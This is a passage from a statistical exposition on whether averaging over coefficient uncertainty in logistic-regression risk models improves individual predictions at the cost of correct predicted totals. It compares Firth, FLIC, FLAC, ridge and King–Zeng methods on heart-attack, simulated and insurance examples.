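$$E\big[(q-\pi)^2\big] = (q-\bar{\pi})^2 + \text{Var}(\pi),$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals the posterior mean. The posterior mean is also the probability that the patient has the event, given the data, the model and the prior.

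If the prior is flat, so that all coefficient values are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior peaks at the maximum likelihood estimate. The plug-in prediction uses only that peak, while averaging uses the whole posterior, so the two predictions can differ even with a flat prior.

### Computing the average

The posterior for a logistic regression has no simple formula. Researchers can draw thousands of coefficient sets from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of random sampling algorithms, and average the predictions. Sadatsafavi and Riley think having to distribute all those draws with a model may discourage medical researchers. They prefer the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The curvature at the peak determines the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a sharper peak means less uncertainty. The finished model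 then consists of the coefficients and this matrix.

A patient's log-odds are a weighted sum of the coefficients, so they are also normally distributed under the approximation:

$$\eta \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu = x^{T}\hat{\beta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = x^{T}\Sigma\, x .$$

Here $x$ includes a 1 for the intercept. The centre $\mu$ gives the plug-in prediction. The spread $\sigma$ is usually larger for patients with unusual characteristics, because the development data contain few people like them.

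For Sam, the 61-year-old heart attack patient, the plug-in risk of 3.2% corresponds to $\mu = -3.41$ in log-odds. The 95% interval, from 1.1% to 8.5%, is 2.12 wide in log-odds. A normal distribution's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so $\sigma$ is about 0.54. Sam's risk is 1.9% at one standard deviation below the centre and 5.4% at one above. These average 3.6%, the posterior mean that Sadatsafavi and Riley report.

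Two points happen to be enough for Sam. Sadatsafavi and Riley use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which extends the same calculation to more points with fixed weights. Using 20 to 30 points gives an almost exact answer.

A shorter formula comes from MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, who called the adjustment "moderation" and found that it improved the predictions of neural networks:

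$$\bar{\pi} \approx \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}\right).$$

In this formula, the $\pi$ under the square root is the number 3.14159…, not a risk, and $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns log-odds back into a probability. For Sam, the square root is 1.056, so the log-odds change from −3.41 to −3.23, which is a risk of 3.8%. With unrounded inputs, Sadatsafavi and Riley get 3.7%.

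The derivation replaces the logistic curve with a probit curve, $\Phi(\lambda\eta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. We can picture an event that happens whenever $\lambda\eta$ plus some standard normal noise exceeds zero. If $\eta$ is itself uncertain, its variance adds to that of the noise, so the total variance is $1+\lambda^2\sigma^2$ and the average probability is exactly

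$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\mu}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) chooses $\lambda$ so that the two curves have the same slope at 50%. The logistic curve's slope there is 1/4 and the probit's is $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$. Going back from the probit to the logistic curve gives MacKay's formula. This step isn't necessary, since computers can evaluate a probit, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that it makes the result more accurate.

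R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* explains King and Zeng's correction in much the same way. Uncertainty about the coefficients widens the distribution on the underlying scale. For a rare event, this puts more of the distribution beyond the threshold at which the event occurs.

MacKay's formula is nearly as accurate as quadrature, but both depend on the normal approximation, which can be poor in small samples. The true posterior is often skewed, in which case its mean differs from its peak. In a comparison for probit and logistic regression, *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations* (2023) found that the normal approximation missed the posterior means by about a quarter of their value on average. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) improved the estimated posterior means of a logistic regression by correcting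 for skew.

### Why averaging moves predictions toward 50%

Below 50%, the logistic curve bends upward, so a step up in log-odds adds more risk than an equal step down removes. For Sam, one standard deviation up adds 2.2 percentage points and one down removes 1.3. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that the average of an upward-bending function is higher than the function's value at the average. Above 50%, the curve bends downward, so the inequality reverses.

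A normal distribution always has some weight on both sides of 50%, so Jensen's inequality alone doesn't settle the matter. But if $\mu$ is below zero, the risks at $\mu+\delta$ and $\mu-\delta$ average more than the risk at $\mu$ for every distance $\delta$. Since a normal distribution gives both points equal weight,

$$\bar{\pi} > \text{logit}^{-1}(\mu) \ \text{ if } \mu < 0, \qquad \bar{\pi} < \text{logit}^{-1}(\mu) \ \text{ if } \mu > 0 .$$

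(Sadatsafavi and Riley print the inequality for positive log-odds the wrong way round, but their text and results agree with the version here.) When $\sigma$ is small, a plug-in risk $\hat{\pi}$ moves by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\hat{\pi}(1-\hat{\pi})(1-2\hat{\pi}) .$$

This is 0.4 percentage points for Sam. Because the shift grows with $\sigma^2$, doubling the uncertainty roughly quadruples it at first. The following posterior means come from averaging over a normal distribution numerically:

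| Plug-in prediction | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 86.6% |

The predictions move toward 50%, not toward the overall event rate. This matters when events are rare, as Forecast B shows. In each of the two groups behind it, the variance of the estimated log-odds is one over the number of events (two and eight) plus one over the number of non-events (78 and 12). That gives $\sigma = 0.72$ without the factor and 0.46 with it. Averaging over the normal approximation and applying the results to the population of 1,000 gives:

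| | 800 people without the factor | 200 people with it | Events implied | O/E | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 5% | 30% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecast B (plug-in) | 2.5% | 40% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Forecast B, averaged | 3.1% | 40.5% | 106 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Both predictions go up. The lower one gets closer to the true risk. The higher one, 40%, is already too high but still below 50%, so it moves slightly further from the true risk. The slope improves, O/E gets worse, and the mean squared error against the true risks falls only from 0.00250 to 0.00246. A method that pulled both predictions toward the overall rate of 10% would have corrected the higher one as well.

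### Four priors for one patient

A prior can supply that kind of pull. Sadatsafavi and Riley compared a flat prior with three others. The Jeffreys prior corresponds to Firth's method and pulls every coefficient, including the intercept, toward zero. The log-F prior pulls only the predictor coefficients toward zero, and the version they used assumes a 95% chance that each predictor's odds ratio lies between 1/39 and 39. The Gaussian prior corresponds to ridge regression, and the data determine how strongly it pulls.

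| Prior | Sam's plug-in risk | Sam's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Log-F | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Gaussian | 4.4% | 4.8% |

For Sam, averaging instead of plugging in one estimate adds 0.4 percentage points under every prior, while replacing the flat prior with the Gaussian one adds three times as much, 1.2 points. The result also depends on the method of computation. A Bayesian ridge regression fitted by MCMC gave a posterior mean of 4.2% rather than 4.8%, although the two versions also differ in how they estimate the strength of the pull. Ordinary ridge regression, without any averaging, gave 5.0%.

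### Results in heart attack patients and simulated data

One patient can't show which prediction is better, so Sadatsafavi and Riley repeated the comparison on many samples from the full GUSTO-I data, in which 2,851 patients (7.0%) died within 30 days. They drew 500 samples at each of three sizes (250, 500 and 1,000 patients), fitted models with seven predictors, and tested them on the patients left out. The samples of 250 had about 17 deaths on average, or 2.5 per predictor.

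The second set of tests used simulated data, so every true risk was known. The fitted models and the true formulas that generated the outcomes each had 5, 10 or 30 predictors, varied independently. Events occurred in 5%, 15% or 30% of cases, and the development data contained 2.5, 5 or 10 events per predictor. They ran 4,500 simulations across all 81 combinations of these four features. Many of the fitted models had different predictors from the true formula, as real models often do.

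In the simulated data with few events per predictor, the approximate posterior mean lowered O/E from near 1 by about 0.05 and moved the calibration slope closer to 1 by a similar amount. With an event rate of 15%, an O/E of 0.95 means the average prediction is 15.8%. The Jeffreys prior gave the lowest ratios because the prior and the averaging both pull predictions toward 50%, but the median O/E stayed above 0.9. In the heart attack data, averaging also worsened O/E and improved the slope.

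Plug-in predictions with the flat or Gaussian prior kept O/E close to 1 in the heart attack data. Ridge regression fitted by MCMC did too, even though it averages over the coefficients, which suggests that averaging does not necessarily distort the expected total.

Whether the individual predictions improved depends partly on how we score them. Sadatsafavi and Riley measured information loss, which for a true risk $\pi$ and a prediction $q$ is

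$$\pi \ln\frac{\pi}{q} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-q} .$$

For someone whose true risk is 5%, a prediction of 2.5% has about twice the information loss of a prediction of 7.5%, although the squared errors are equal. Information loss therefore penalizes predictions that are too close to zero more heavily, and averaging raises those predictions. In small simulated samples, the posterior mean had less information loss than the plug-in prediction. The two differed little in squared error or in how well they ranked people by risk. The posterior mean usually scored better on treatment decisions.

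Under a flat prior, the posterior mean did worse on squared error in the small heart attack samples. A likely reason is that some samples contained no deaths in a small group of patients. For example, 3.5% of the trial's patients had their heart attack in a location classed as "other", or about nine people in a sample of 250. If their death rate was the usual 7%, none of the nine would die in about half of all samples. Maximum likelihood then drives the coefficient for that location toward minus infinity, and software reports a huge negative number with a far larger standard error. The plug-in risk for such patients is close to zero, but MacKay's formula divides the log-odds by so much that the averaged risk is near 50%. Both predictions are poor, but 50% adds more squared error because it is much further from 7%.

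This problem comes from combining a flat prior with the normal approximation. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend using at least a mild shrinkage prior unless the sample is very large, because both kinds of prediction varied widely under the flat prior.

They also checked the 95% intervals for individual risks in the simulated data. On average, the intervals contained the true risk 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the prior and the number of events. The approximate ridge method had the lowest coverage, at 92% to 93%. With 2.5 events per predictor, its coverage had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across simulations, so some models' intervals contained the true risk much less often than average.

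When a model had the wrong form, Sadatsafavi and Riley compared its intervals with a "true value" defined as the prediction that the same model would make with unlimited data. The coverage figures therefore show that the intervals account well for chance in the development data, but not that they would contain a patient's actual risk when the model omits an important predictor.

The same test gives some support for raising low predictions. Under the normal approximation, half of the posterior for a person's risk lies below the plug-in prediction. But with a flat prior and 2.5 events per predictor, only 41.5% of the true risks were below it. Events were less common than non-events in every design, so this is consistent with the downward bias of maximum likelihood log-odds for rare events.

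Sadatsafavi and Riley conclude from these results that researchers should "not fixate on the O/E ratio" and should accept a small error in the total in return for better individual predictions. In small samples, the improvements in slope and information loss support the claim that individual predictions are better. The squared errors support it much less, and with more events per predictor the averaged and plug-in predictions become nearly the same.

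### Calibrated on average

Theory provides a separate argument for the posterior mean. If the model and prior are right, its predictions are calibrated on average, and Li (2007), in *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features*, gives a short proof. Imagine a process that draws coefficients from the prior, uses them to generate development data $D$, and then generates a new patient with predictor values $x$ and outcome $Y$. We repeat the whole process many times and keep only the cases in which the posterior mean $\bar{\pi}$ fell in some range $R$, such as 20% to 30%. Then

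$$\Pr(Y=1,\ \bar{\pi}\in R) = E\big[\Pr(Y=1\mid D,x)\,\mathbf{1}(\bar{\pi}\in R)\big] = E\big[\bar{\pi}\,\mathbf{1}(\bar{\pi}\in R)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last step works because the posterior mean is, by definition, the probability of the event given $D$ and $x$. Dividing both ends by the probability that a prediction falls in the range shows that the event rate among the selected cases equals their average prediction. A plug-in prediction generally differs from that conditional probability, so the proof doesn't apply to it. If the range runs from 0 to 100%, the same argument shows that the total is correct on average too.

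The average here covers all the coefficients the prior allows, not just the true ones. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that everyone's risk is 5% or that everyone's risk is 15%. The posterior mean is then 10% for everyone, which is right on average over many such situations, but in any one of them O/E will be about 0.5 or about 1.5.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) state in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who never learn the outcomes should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Patients whose predictions come from the same fixed model, as in this example, don't meet this condition, because an error in one coefficient affects many of those predictions at once.

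Dawid proved that a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of days, provided that the choice to include a day doesn't depend on that day's outcome. If the forecaster's model includes the process that generates the events, and the prior doesn't rule that process out, the forecasts do become calibrated under fairly weak conditions. But the forecaster must be certain of calibration even if the model is wrong. In Dawid's account, a forecaster who follows the rules of probability has to dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong, and he saw this as a serious problem for the theory. Oakes (1985) then proved that no prior can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of events.

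In large datasets the guarantee can apply to a single fitted model, not only to an average over many. It does so for the Bayesian classifier that Clarté and colleagues studied. With ten cases per predictor, this classifier misclassified 17.3% of new cases and unpenalised logistic regression misclassified 17.4%, compared with 14.8% for someone who knew the true coefficients. Averaging removed the over-confidence of the plug-in predictions but barely improved the accuracy of the yes/no classifications. The Bayesian predictions were moderately calibrated but not correct for each individual, because people with the same prediction still had widely different true risks.

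Clarté and colleagues gave their Bayesian method the correct prior and the correct amount of noise in the outcomes, neither of which a medical researcher would know. Some statisticians look for priors that make predictions calibrated whatever the true parameter values are. According to *The predictive discrepancy* (2026), such priors give exact calibration for many simple models. For models with several parameters, the best prior often depends on the data, and the calibration is only approximate.

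A Bayesian model can also be miscalibrated if it ignores how the researcher chose its predictors. Li simulated 200 training cases with 10,000 yes/no characteristics and kept the ten most strongly correlated with the outcome. A model fitted to those ten as if they were the only ones ever measured gave 263 of 2,000 new cases a probability above 90%. Those predictions averaged 94.5%, but only 59% of the cases had the outcome. When Li made the model account for having discarded the other 9,990 characteristics because of their weak correlations, it no longer gave any case a probability above 90%. Some predictions were still too high. In one group of 480 cases, the average prediction was 64% and the event rate was 53%. Li attributes the remaining error to the sampling algorithm rather than the theory.

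## Whether better individual probabilities require giving up correct totals

When events are rare, the approximate posterior means tested by Sadatsafavi and Riley make individual predictions less extreme but also raise the predicted total. Other shrinkage methods leave the total unchanged, so a forecaster can make predictions less extreme without raising it. We can compare the individual errors of methods that change the total with those of methods that don't.

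### Firth's penalty and two repairs

Heinze, Ploner and colleagues (2023), in *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression*, the manual for their R software, write the quantity that Firth's method maximises as

$$\ell(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln |I(\beta)| .$$

The first term is the usual log-likelihood. The second is a penalty, the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, in which $|I(\beta)|$ is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. Each person contributes to this matrix in proportion to $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, which is largest at a risk of 50%, so the penalty favours coefficients that give predictions closer to 50%. Firth designed it to reduce the bias of the coefficients in small samples.

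The penalty adds a term to each score equation:

$$\sum_i \Big[(y_i-\hat{\pi}_i) + h_i\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-\hat{\pi}_i\big)\Big]\,x_{ij} = 0 .$$

Here $h_i$ is person $i$'s leverage, which measures how strongly that person's own record affects their fitted risk. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, or $p+1$ with $p$ predictors and an intercept. The intercept's equation becomes

$$\sum_i \hat{\pi}_i - \sum_i y_i = \sum_i h_i\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-\hat{\pi}_i\big) .$$

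When events are rare, nearly every term on the right is positive, and the predicted total is too high by almost half an event per coefficient. For example, with ten predictors, an intercept, and predictions of about 6%, the excess is roughly $11 \times 0.44$, or 4.8 events.

As Puhr and colleagues explain, the penalty generally adds two invented records for each real person, one with the event and one without, each with that person's predictor values and a weight of $h_i/2$. The half-people it adds to a two-by-two table are a simple case of this.

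Their first repair, FLIC, keeps Firth's coefficients for the predictors and refits only the intercept by maximum likelihood. Their second, FLAC, keeps the invented records but adds a yes/no predictor that marks them. The marker's score equation makes the errors among the invented records add up to zero. The intercept's equation does the same for all records together, so the errors among the real people must add up to zero too. The researcher sets the marker to 0 when predicting a new patient's risk.

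For the table of 105 people used earlier, in which six had the event, the methods give:

| | 100 people without the risk factor | 5 people with it | Events implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.0% | 6.0 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25.0% | 6.7 |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.8% | 6.0 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.8% | 6.0 |

FLIC lowers both of Firth's predictions. FLAC also brings the two groups' predictions closer together than maximum likelihood does. The risk factor has no effect among the invented records, so once those records have their own baseline, they only pull the factor's coefficient toward zero.

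The log-F prior avoids the problem from the start. Sadatsafavi and Riley explain that it can be applied by adding two invented records for each predictor, one with the event and one without, and entering zero for everything else, including the intercept. These records drop out of the intercept's score equation, so the predicted and observed totals still match. Ridge regression also preserves the total, as explained earlier.

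### Comparing the methods in 45 settings

Puhr and colleagues compared these methods in the ten-predictor simulations described earlier, which covered 45 settings, including some in which the predictors had no effect. Firth's method inflated the predicted total the most, by 19.4%, in the setting with 500 cases, a 5% event rate and no predictor effects. This is the excess calculated above, 4.8 events over an expected 25.

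In the same setting, King and Zeng's approximate Bayesian method inflated the total by 38.8%. It starts from coefficients corrected for small-sample bias, for which Puhr and colleagues used Firth's. It then adds to each predicted risk $\tilde{\pi}_i$

$$C_i = \big(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tilde{\pi}_i\big)\,\tilde{\pi}_i(1-\tilde{\pi}_i)\,\sigma_i^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the person's estimated log-odds. This is the approximate shift from averaging over a normal distribution when the uncertainty is small. But $\tilde{\pi}_i(1-\tilde{\pi}_i)\sigma_i^2$ is the leverage $h_i$, so the corrections add up to exactly the excess that Firth's penalty has already caused. The method therefore doubles the error in the total.

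The following results are for 500 cases and a 5% event rate. Typical errors are in percentage points, and slopes are averages over the simulated datasets.

| | Excess in total, weaker effects | Typical error, weaker effects | Typical error, stronger effects | Slope, weaker effects | Slope, stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 4.03 | 4.69 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Firth | 18% | 4.30 | 4.72 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
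| King and Zeng | 36% | 4.77 | 4.95 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Log-F | 0 | 3.91 | 4.53 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| FLIC | 0 | 3.75 | 4.37 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| FLAC | 0 | 3.60 | 4.35 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ridge | 0 | 2.82 | 4.24 | 1.28 | 1.17 |

The two methods with the wrong total also have the largest individual errors, and all four shrinkage methods that keep the total correct have smaller ones than maximum likelihood. Across the 45 settings, FLIC reduced the typical error by up to 16.2% compared with Firth's method, and FLAC by up to 23.4%.

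Correcting the average accounts for only part of this improvement. With weaker effects, Firth's predictions were 0.87 percentage points too high on average, which accounts for about a sixth of the difference in squared error between Firth and FLIC. Most of the rest probably arises because the highest predictions were often too high, and lowering everyone's log-odds reduces those predictions by the most percentage points.

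King and Zeng's method also made the calibration slope slightly worse, whereas the posterior means tested by Sadatsafavi and Riley improved it. When events are rare, averaging raises both low and high predictions. It raises them most for people with unusual predictor values, some of whom already have the highest predicted risks.

Ridge had the smallest typical error in 44 of the 45 settings, in one case 52% below the next best method. Its weakness is that researchers must also estimate the strength of its penalty from the data. With weaker effects, its slope had a standard deviation of 0.85 across datasets, compared with 0.16 for maximum likelihood. In some samples ridge gives nearly everyone the same prediction, which makes the slope very large and raises its average. Sadatsafavi and Riley saw this in many of their simulated datasets with few predictors. Ridge's confidence intervals for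 the coefficients were also unreliable, so Puhr and colleagues recommend FLAC or a mild Cauchy prior to researchers who need confidence intervals. The Cauchy prior slightly affects the intercept, but it never changed the average total by as much as 0.3%.

King and Zeng knew their method biases the probabilities upward. They recommended it because, in their simulations, its typical error was smaller than that of ordinary logistic regression or a version that subtracts $C_i$ instead of adding it. Subtracting $C_i$ from Firth's predictions restores the correct total, although in 17 of the settings it gave some people impossible risks, such as −2%. Puhr and colleagues found that adding $C_i$ often gave larger errors than subtracting it, and that both versions were worse than FLIC, FLAC, log-F and ridge in every setting with rare events.

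Differences in design may explain why the two studies disagree. King and Zeng used one predictor and plotted the error at each of its values. Their method's advantage appeared where the predictor, and therefore the risk, was high. Puhr and colleagues used ten predictors and measured the error over everyone in the data, most of whom had low risks. When they briefly tried data in which events and non-events were equally common, adding $C_i$ did better than subtracting it.

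The inflated totals also appear in real data. Of 440 patients who had minimally invasive heart surgery in Jena, 16 had complications where the surgeons had inserted tubes into their blood vessels. With five predictors, Firth's method implied 18.4 complications and King and Zeng's implied 20.8. We can't compare the errors in individual patients' probabilities here, because the patients' true risks are unknown.

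### Exact averaging keeps the total

The exact posterior mean keeps the predicted total equal to the observed total, as long as the prior is flat for the intercept. Sadatsafavi and Riley state that the posterior mean does not preserve this exact match, even with a flat prior, which is true of the normal approximation they used.

Write $L(\beta)$ for the probability of the development data under coefficients $\beta$, and $p(\beta)$ for a prior that doesn't depend on the intercept $\beta_0$. The slope of $\ln L$ with respect to the intercept is the sum of the errors, so

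$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_0}\big[L(\beta)\,p(\beta)\big] = L(\beta)\,p(\beta)\sum_i\big(y_i-\pi_i(\beta)\big) .$$

Now hold the other coefficients fixed and integrate both sides over every possible intercept. The integral of a slope is the difference between the function's values at the two ends. As the intercept goes to plus infinity, every predicted risk approaches 100%, so a single person without the event is enough to make $L$ approach zero. As it goes to minus infinity, a single person with the event does the same. The left side therefore integrates to zero, and it stays zero when we integrate over the other coefficients too. Dividing by the integral of $L(\beta)p(\beta)$ turns the right side into a posterior average:

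$$E\Big[\sum_i \big(y_i-\pi_i(\beta)\big)\,\Big|\,D\Big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \bar{\pi}_i = \sum_i y_i .$$

The proof requires at least one person with the event, at least one without it, and a proper posterior, meaning that the integral we divided by is finite. With flat priors on all coefficients, the posterior is improper if, for example, nobody with a certain characteristic had the event, as happened in some small samples of heart attack patients. A prior that pulls the predictor coefficients toward zero prevents this, and the proof still holds, even if the data determine how strong the pull is.

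The Jeffreys prior depends on the intercept, so the result doesn't cover it. A weak prior on the intercept does little harm. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the same calculation gives

$$\sum_i \bar{\pi}_i - \sum_i y_i = -\frac{E[\beta_0 \mid D]}{s^2} .$$

With $s = 10$ and a posterior mean of −3 for the intercept, the predicted total is 0.03 events too high.

We can check the result on 100 people with five events and no predictors. Each method then gives everyone the same risk, so that risk, as a percentage, equals the number of events the method predicts.

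| | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% |
| Exact posterior mean, flat prior on the log-odds | 5.0% |
| Normal approximation to that posterior mean | 5.5% |
| Firth | 5.4% |
| King and Zeng | 5.9% |

The exact posterior for the risk is a beta distribution with a mean of 5/100. (A flat prior on the log-odds differs from the flat prior on the risk itself used in an earlier example, which would give 6/102, or 5.9%.)

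By Jensen's inequality, averaging still gives a higher risk than plugging in the mean log-odds. But the exact posterior has a longer tail toward low log-odds, which puts its mean at −3.04, below its peak of −2.94, and this exactly offsets the increase from averaging. The normal approximation puts the mean at the peak, so the increase is no longer offset. King and Zeng's method moves the centre upward before averaging, which takes the total further from the five events observed.

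For Forecast B, the same calculation with flat priors gives exact posterior means of 2/80 and 8/20 for the two groups, which equal the plug-in predictions of 2.5% and 40%. So the slight improvement from averaging that was reported earlier came entirely from the normal approximation.

A ridge penalty has a much larger effect. If the researcher subtracts $\lambda\beta_1^2$ from the log-likelihood, where $\beta_1$ is the risk factor's coefficient, $\lambda = 0.48$ gives predictions of 5% and 30%, which are the true risks. Nobody could choose that value without knowing the true risks, so the table shows half and twice that value. Each set of predictions is applied to the population of 1,000, in which 100 events are expected.

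| | 800 people without the factor | 200 people with it | Events implied | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, or exact posterior mean with flat priors | 2.5% | 40% | 100 | 0.0025 |
| Normal approximation | 3.1% | 40.5% | 106 | 0.0025 |
| Normal approximation, intercept refitted | 2.9% | 38.4% | 100 | 0.0018 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.24 | 4.0% | 34% | 100 | 0.0004 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.95 | 6.3% | 25% | 100 | 0.0007 |

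Both ridge fits reduce the error by more than 70% without changing the total. Refitting the intercept after the normal approximation also helps, because it moves the 40.5% prediction in the right direction. Researchers who prefer the approximation for its convenience could add this step, although Sadatsafavi and Riley did not include it in their comparison.

The example favours ridge because the true risks are fairly close together and the sample exaggerates the difference between them. If a sample understated the difference, the same penalty would make the predictions worse. The simulations by Puhr and colleagues are better evidence that ridge usually helps.

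Flat-prior averaging can still change individual predictions in models with several predictors. The derivation applies to every coefficient with a flat prior, so exact posterior means satisfy all the score equations that maximum likelihood satisfies. With one yes/no predictor, only one set of predictions satisfies them. When there are more types of people than coefficients, other sets can too, because posterior means don't have to follow the logistic formula.

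This explains why O/E stayed close to 1 in the heart attack data when Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted ridge regression by MCMC, which does not rely on the normal approximation. The drop of about 0.05 in O/E that they report for posterior means with a flat prior therefore comes from the approximation, and averaging does not have to cause it.

### When a correct total does cost accuracy

These results depend on the canonical link, here the log-odds. With another link, correcting the total makes the coefficients less precise. Wüthrich compares three corrections:

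- The analyst can fit the model as though the outcomes had a different distribution, one for which the chosen link is canonical. For a logarithmic link, this means treating yes/no outcomes as Poisson counts.
- The analyst can fit the model normally and then shift the intercept, which is probably the most common practice in the industry. With a logarithmic link, this multiplies everyone's prediction by the same factor.
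- The analyst can search for the most likely coefficients among only those that give the correct total.

To measure the cost, Wüthrich uses the expected information loss relative to the true model. In a large sample of $n$ cases with $p$ predictors, it is about $(p+1)/2n$ for ordinary maximum likelihood and

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(p+1+\frac{\tau^2-a}{a}\right)$$

for the constrained search. When all cases have equal weight, we can write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a person's outcome and $u$ for the rate at which their predicted mean changes with the linear predictor. Then

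$$\tau^2 = E[\sigma^2], \quad m = E[u\,x], \quad H = E\!\left[\frac{u^2}{\sigma^2}\,x x^{T}\right], \quad a = m^{T}H^{-1}m ,$$

where $x$ includes a 1 for the intercept. The quantity $\tau^2 - a$ is the part of the variation in the total error that the score equations do not already account for.

With the canonical link, $u = \sigma^2$. The vector $m$ is then the first column of $H$, so $H^{-1}m$ is a 1 followed by zeros, and $a$ is the first entry of $m$. That entry is $E[\sigma^2]$, which equals $\tau^2$, so the extra term vanishes. The intercept's score equation already requires the total error to be zero, so imposing the same condition again does not change the estimates.

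The cost can be small with other links too. Take three equally large groups with true risks of 5%, 20% and 80%, and a model with a logarithmic link and one predictor equal to 0, 1 and 2. The formulas give an increase in information loss of 0.8% for the constrained search, 1.1% for the shifted intercept and 4.2% for the Poisson method. Wüthrich proves that the constrained search never does worse than the other two in large samples. (ChatGPT generated the proof, and Wüthrich checked and refined it.)

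The theorem assumes that the analyst knows how the outcome's variance depends on its mean. This holds automatically for yes/no outcomes if the risk model is right, but not for claim costs. The theorem also does not cover small samples or penalised fits. FLIC improves on Firth, which shows that correcting the intercept can reduce individual errors when a penalty caused the wrong total.

### How much weight to give O/E

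Sadatsafavi and Riley support their advice not to fixate on O/E by citing the well-known result that posterior means under a proper prior are generally biased in finite samples. That result concerns the average estimate for someone with a given true risk and doesn't imply a wrong total. Ridge regression has this kind of bias too, tending to underestimate high risks and overestimate low ones, but these errors cancel in the development data.

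A better reason not to insist on an exact match is that the development data may have an unusual event rate, and matching it would then make the predicted total less accurate in new data. Suppose a sample of 100 people contains 13 events, but a researcher has good evidence from elsewhere that the rate is about 10% and gives that evidence as much weight as another 100 people. Ignoring predictors, the combined estimate is $(13+10)/200$, or 11.5%. Using this estimate instead of 13% worsens O/E in the development data from 1 to 1.13, but if the true rate is 10%, it improves O/E in new data from 0.77 to 0.87.

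Actuaries also care about future totals. Charpentier and colleagues justify the balance requirement by assuming that past claims are representative of next year's. Denuit and Trufin (2024) say in *Convex and Lorenz orders under balance correction in nonlife insurance pricing* that predictions from machine-learning models don't qualify as pure premiums if they don't balance income and claims, however strongly they correlate with claims.

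Charpentier and colleagues propose a correction that changes the individual prices as well as the total. After fitting any model, the insurer takes a second step, replacing each predicted premium with the average claims of customers who had similar predicted premiums. Customers who pay the same price then cover their own claims on average, which is the insurance version of moderate calibration. If the insurer has enough data to estimate these averages well, the second step lowers the squared error of the individual prices and corrects the total. Charpentier and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work that using the same data for both steps can cause overfitting.

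In peer-to-peer insurance, members divide the actual losses among themselves at the end of the year, so their payments must exactly equal those losses in total. Wüthrich points out that a model with the canonical link can set these payments directly, because its fitted values already have the right sum.

A conventional insurer sets prices in advance, and next year's claims will differ from the predicted total however the insurer fits the model. With 1,000 expected claims, chance alone typically moves the number by about 3%. Firth's method with ten predictors would add about five claims to the predicted total, or 0.5%, which is too little to matter. With 25 expected claims, the same five would add about 20%. Chance variation is also about 20%, but it averages out over many years or many small portfolios. The excess from Firth's method would not, because it is always in the same direction.

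## How the choice changes decisions

An insurer may worry about a few extra expected claims, but a doctor deciding whether to treat Sam needs only Sam's own probability. Sadatsafavi and Riley estimated Sam's risk from the same 500 patients and got values between 3.2% and 5.0%, depending on the method. If the doctor treats everyone with a risk of at least 4%, the method determines whether Sam gets the treatment.

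### Where a treatment threshold comes from

Suppose a treatment gives a benefit $B$ to someone who would otherwise have the event, and does harm $H$ to someone who would not. For a person with risk $\pi$, the expected gain from treatment is

$$G(\pi) = B\pi - H(1-\pi) .$$

The gain is positive when the risk is above the threshold

$$z = \frac{H}{B+H}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{z}{1-z} = \frac{H}{B} .$$

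Sadatsafavi and Riley take this argument from a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. A threshold of 10% means the benefit is nine times the harm. For ovarian tumours, where the decision is between advanced and conservative surgery, 10% is a common recommendation. But clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds between 5% and 40%. Those differences reflect how people weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation, so no statistical property of the model can resolve them.

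When the risk itself is uncertain, the doctor can average the gain over its possible values. Because $G$ is a straight line in $\pi$,

$$E[G(\pi)] = B\,E[\pi] - H\,(1-E[\pi]) = G(E[\pi]) .$$

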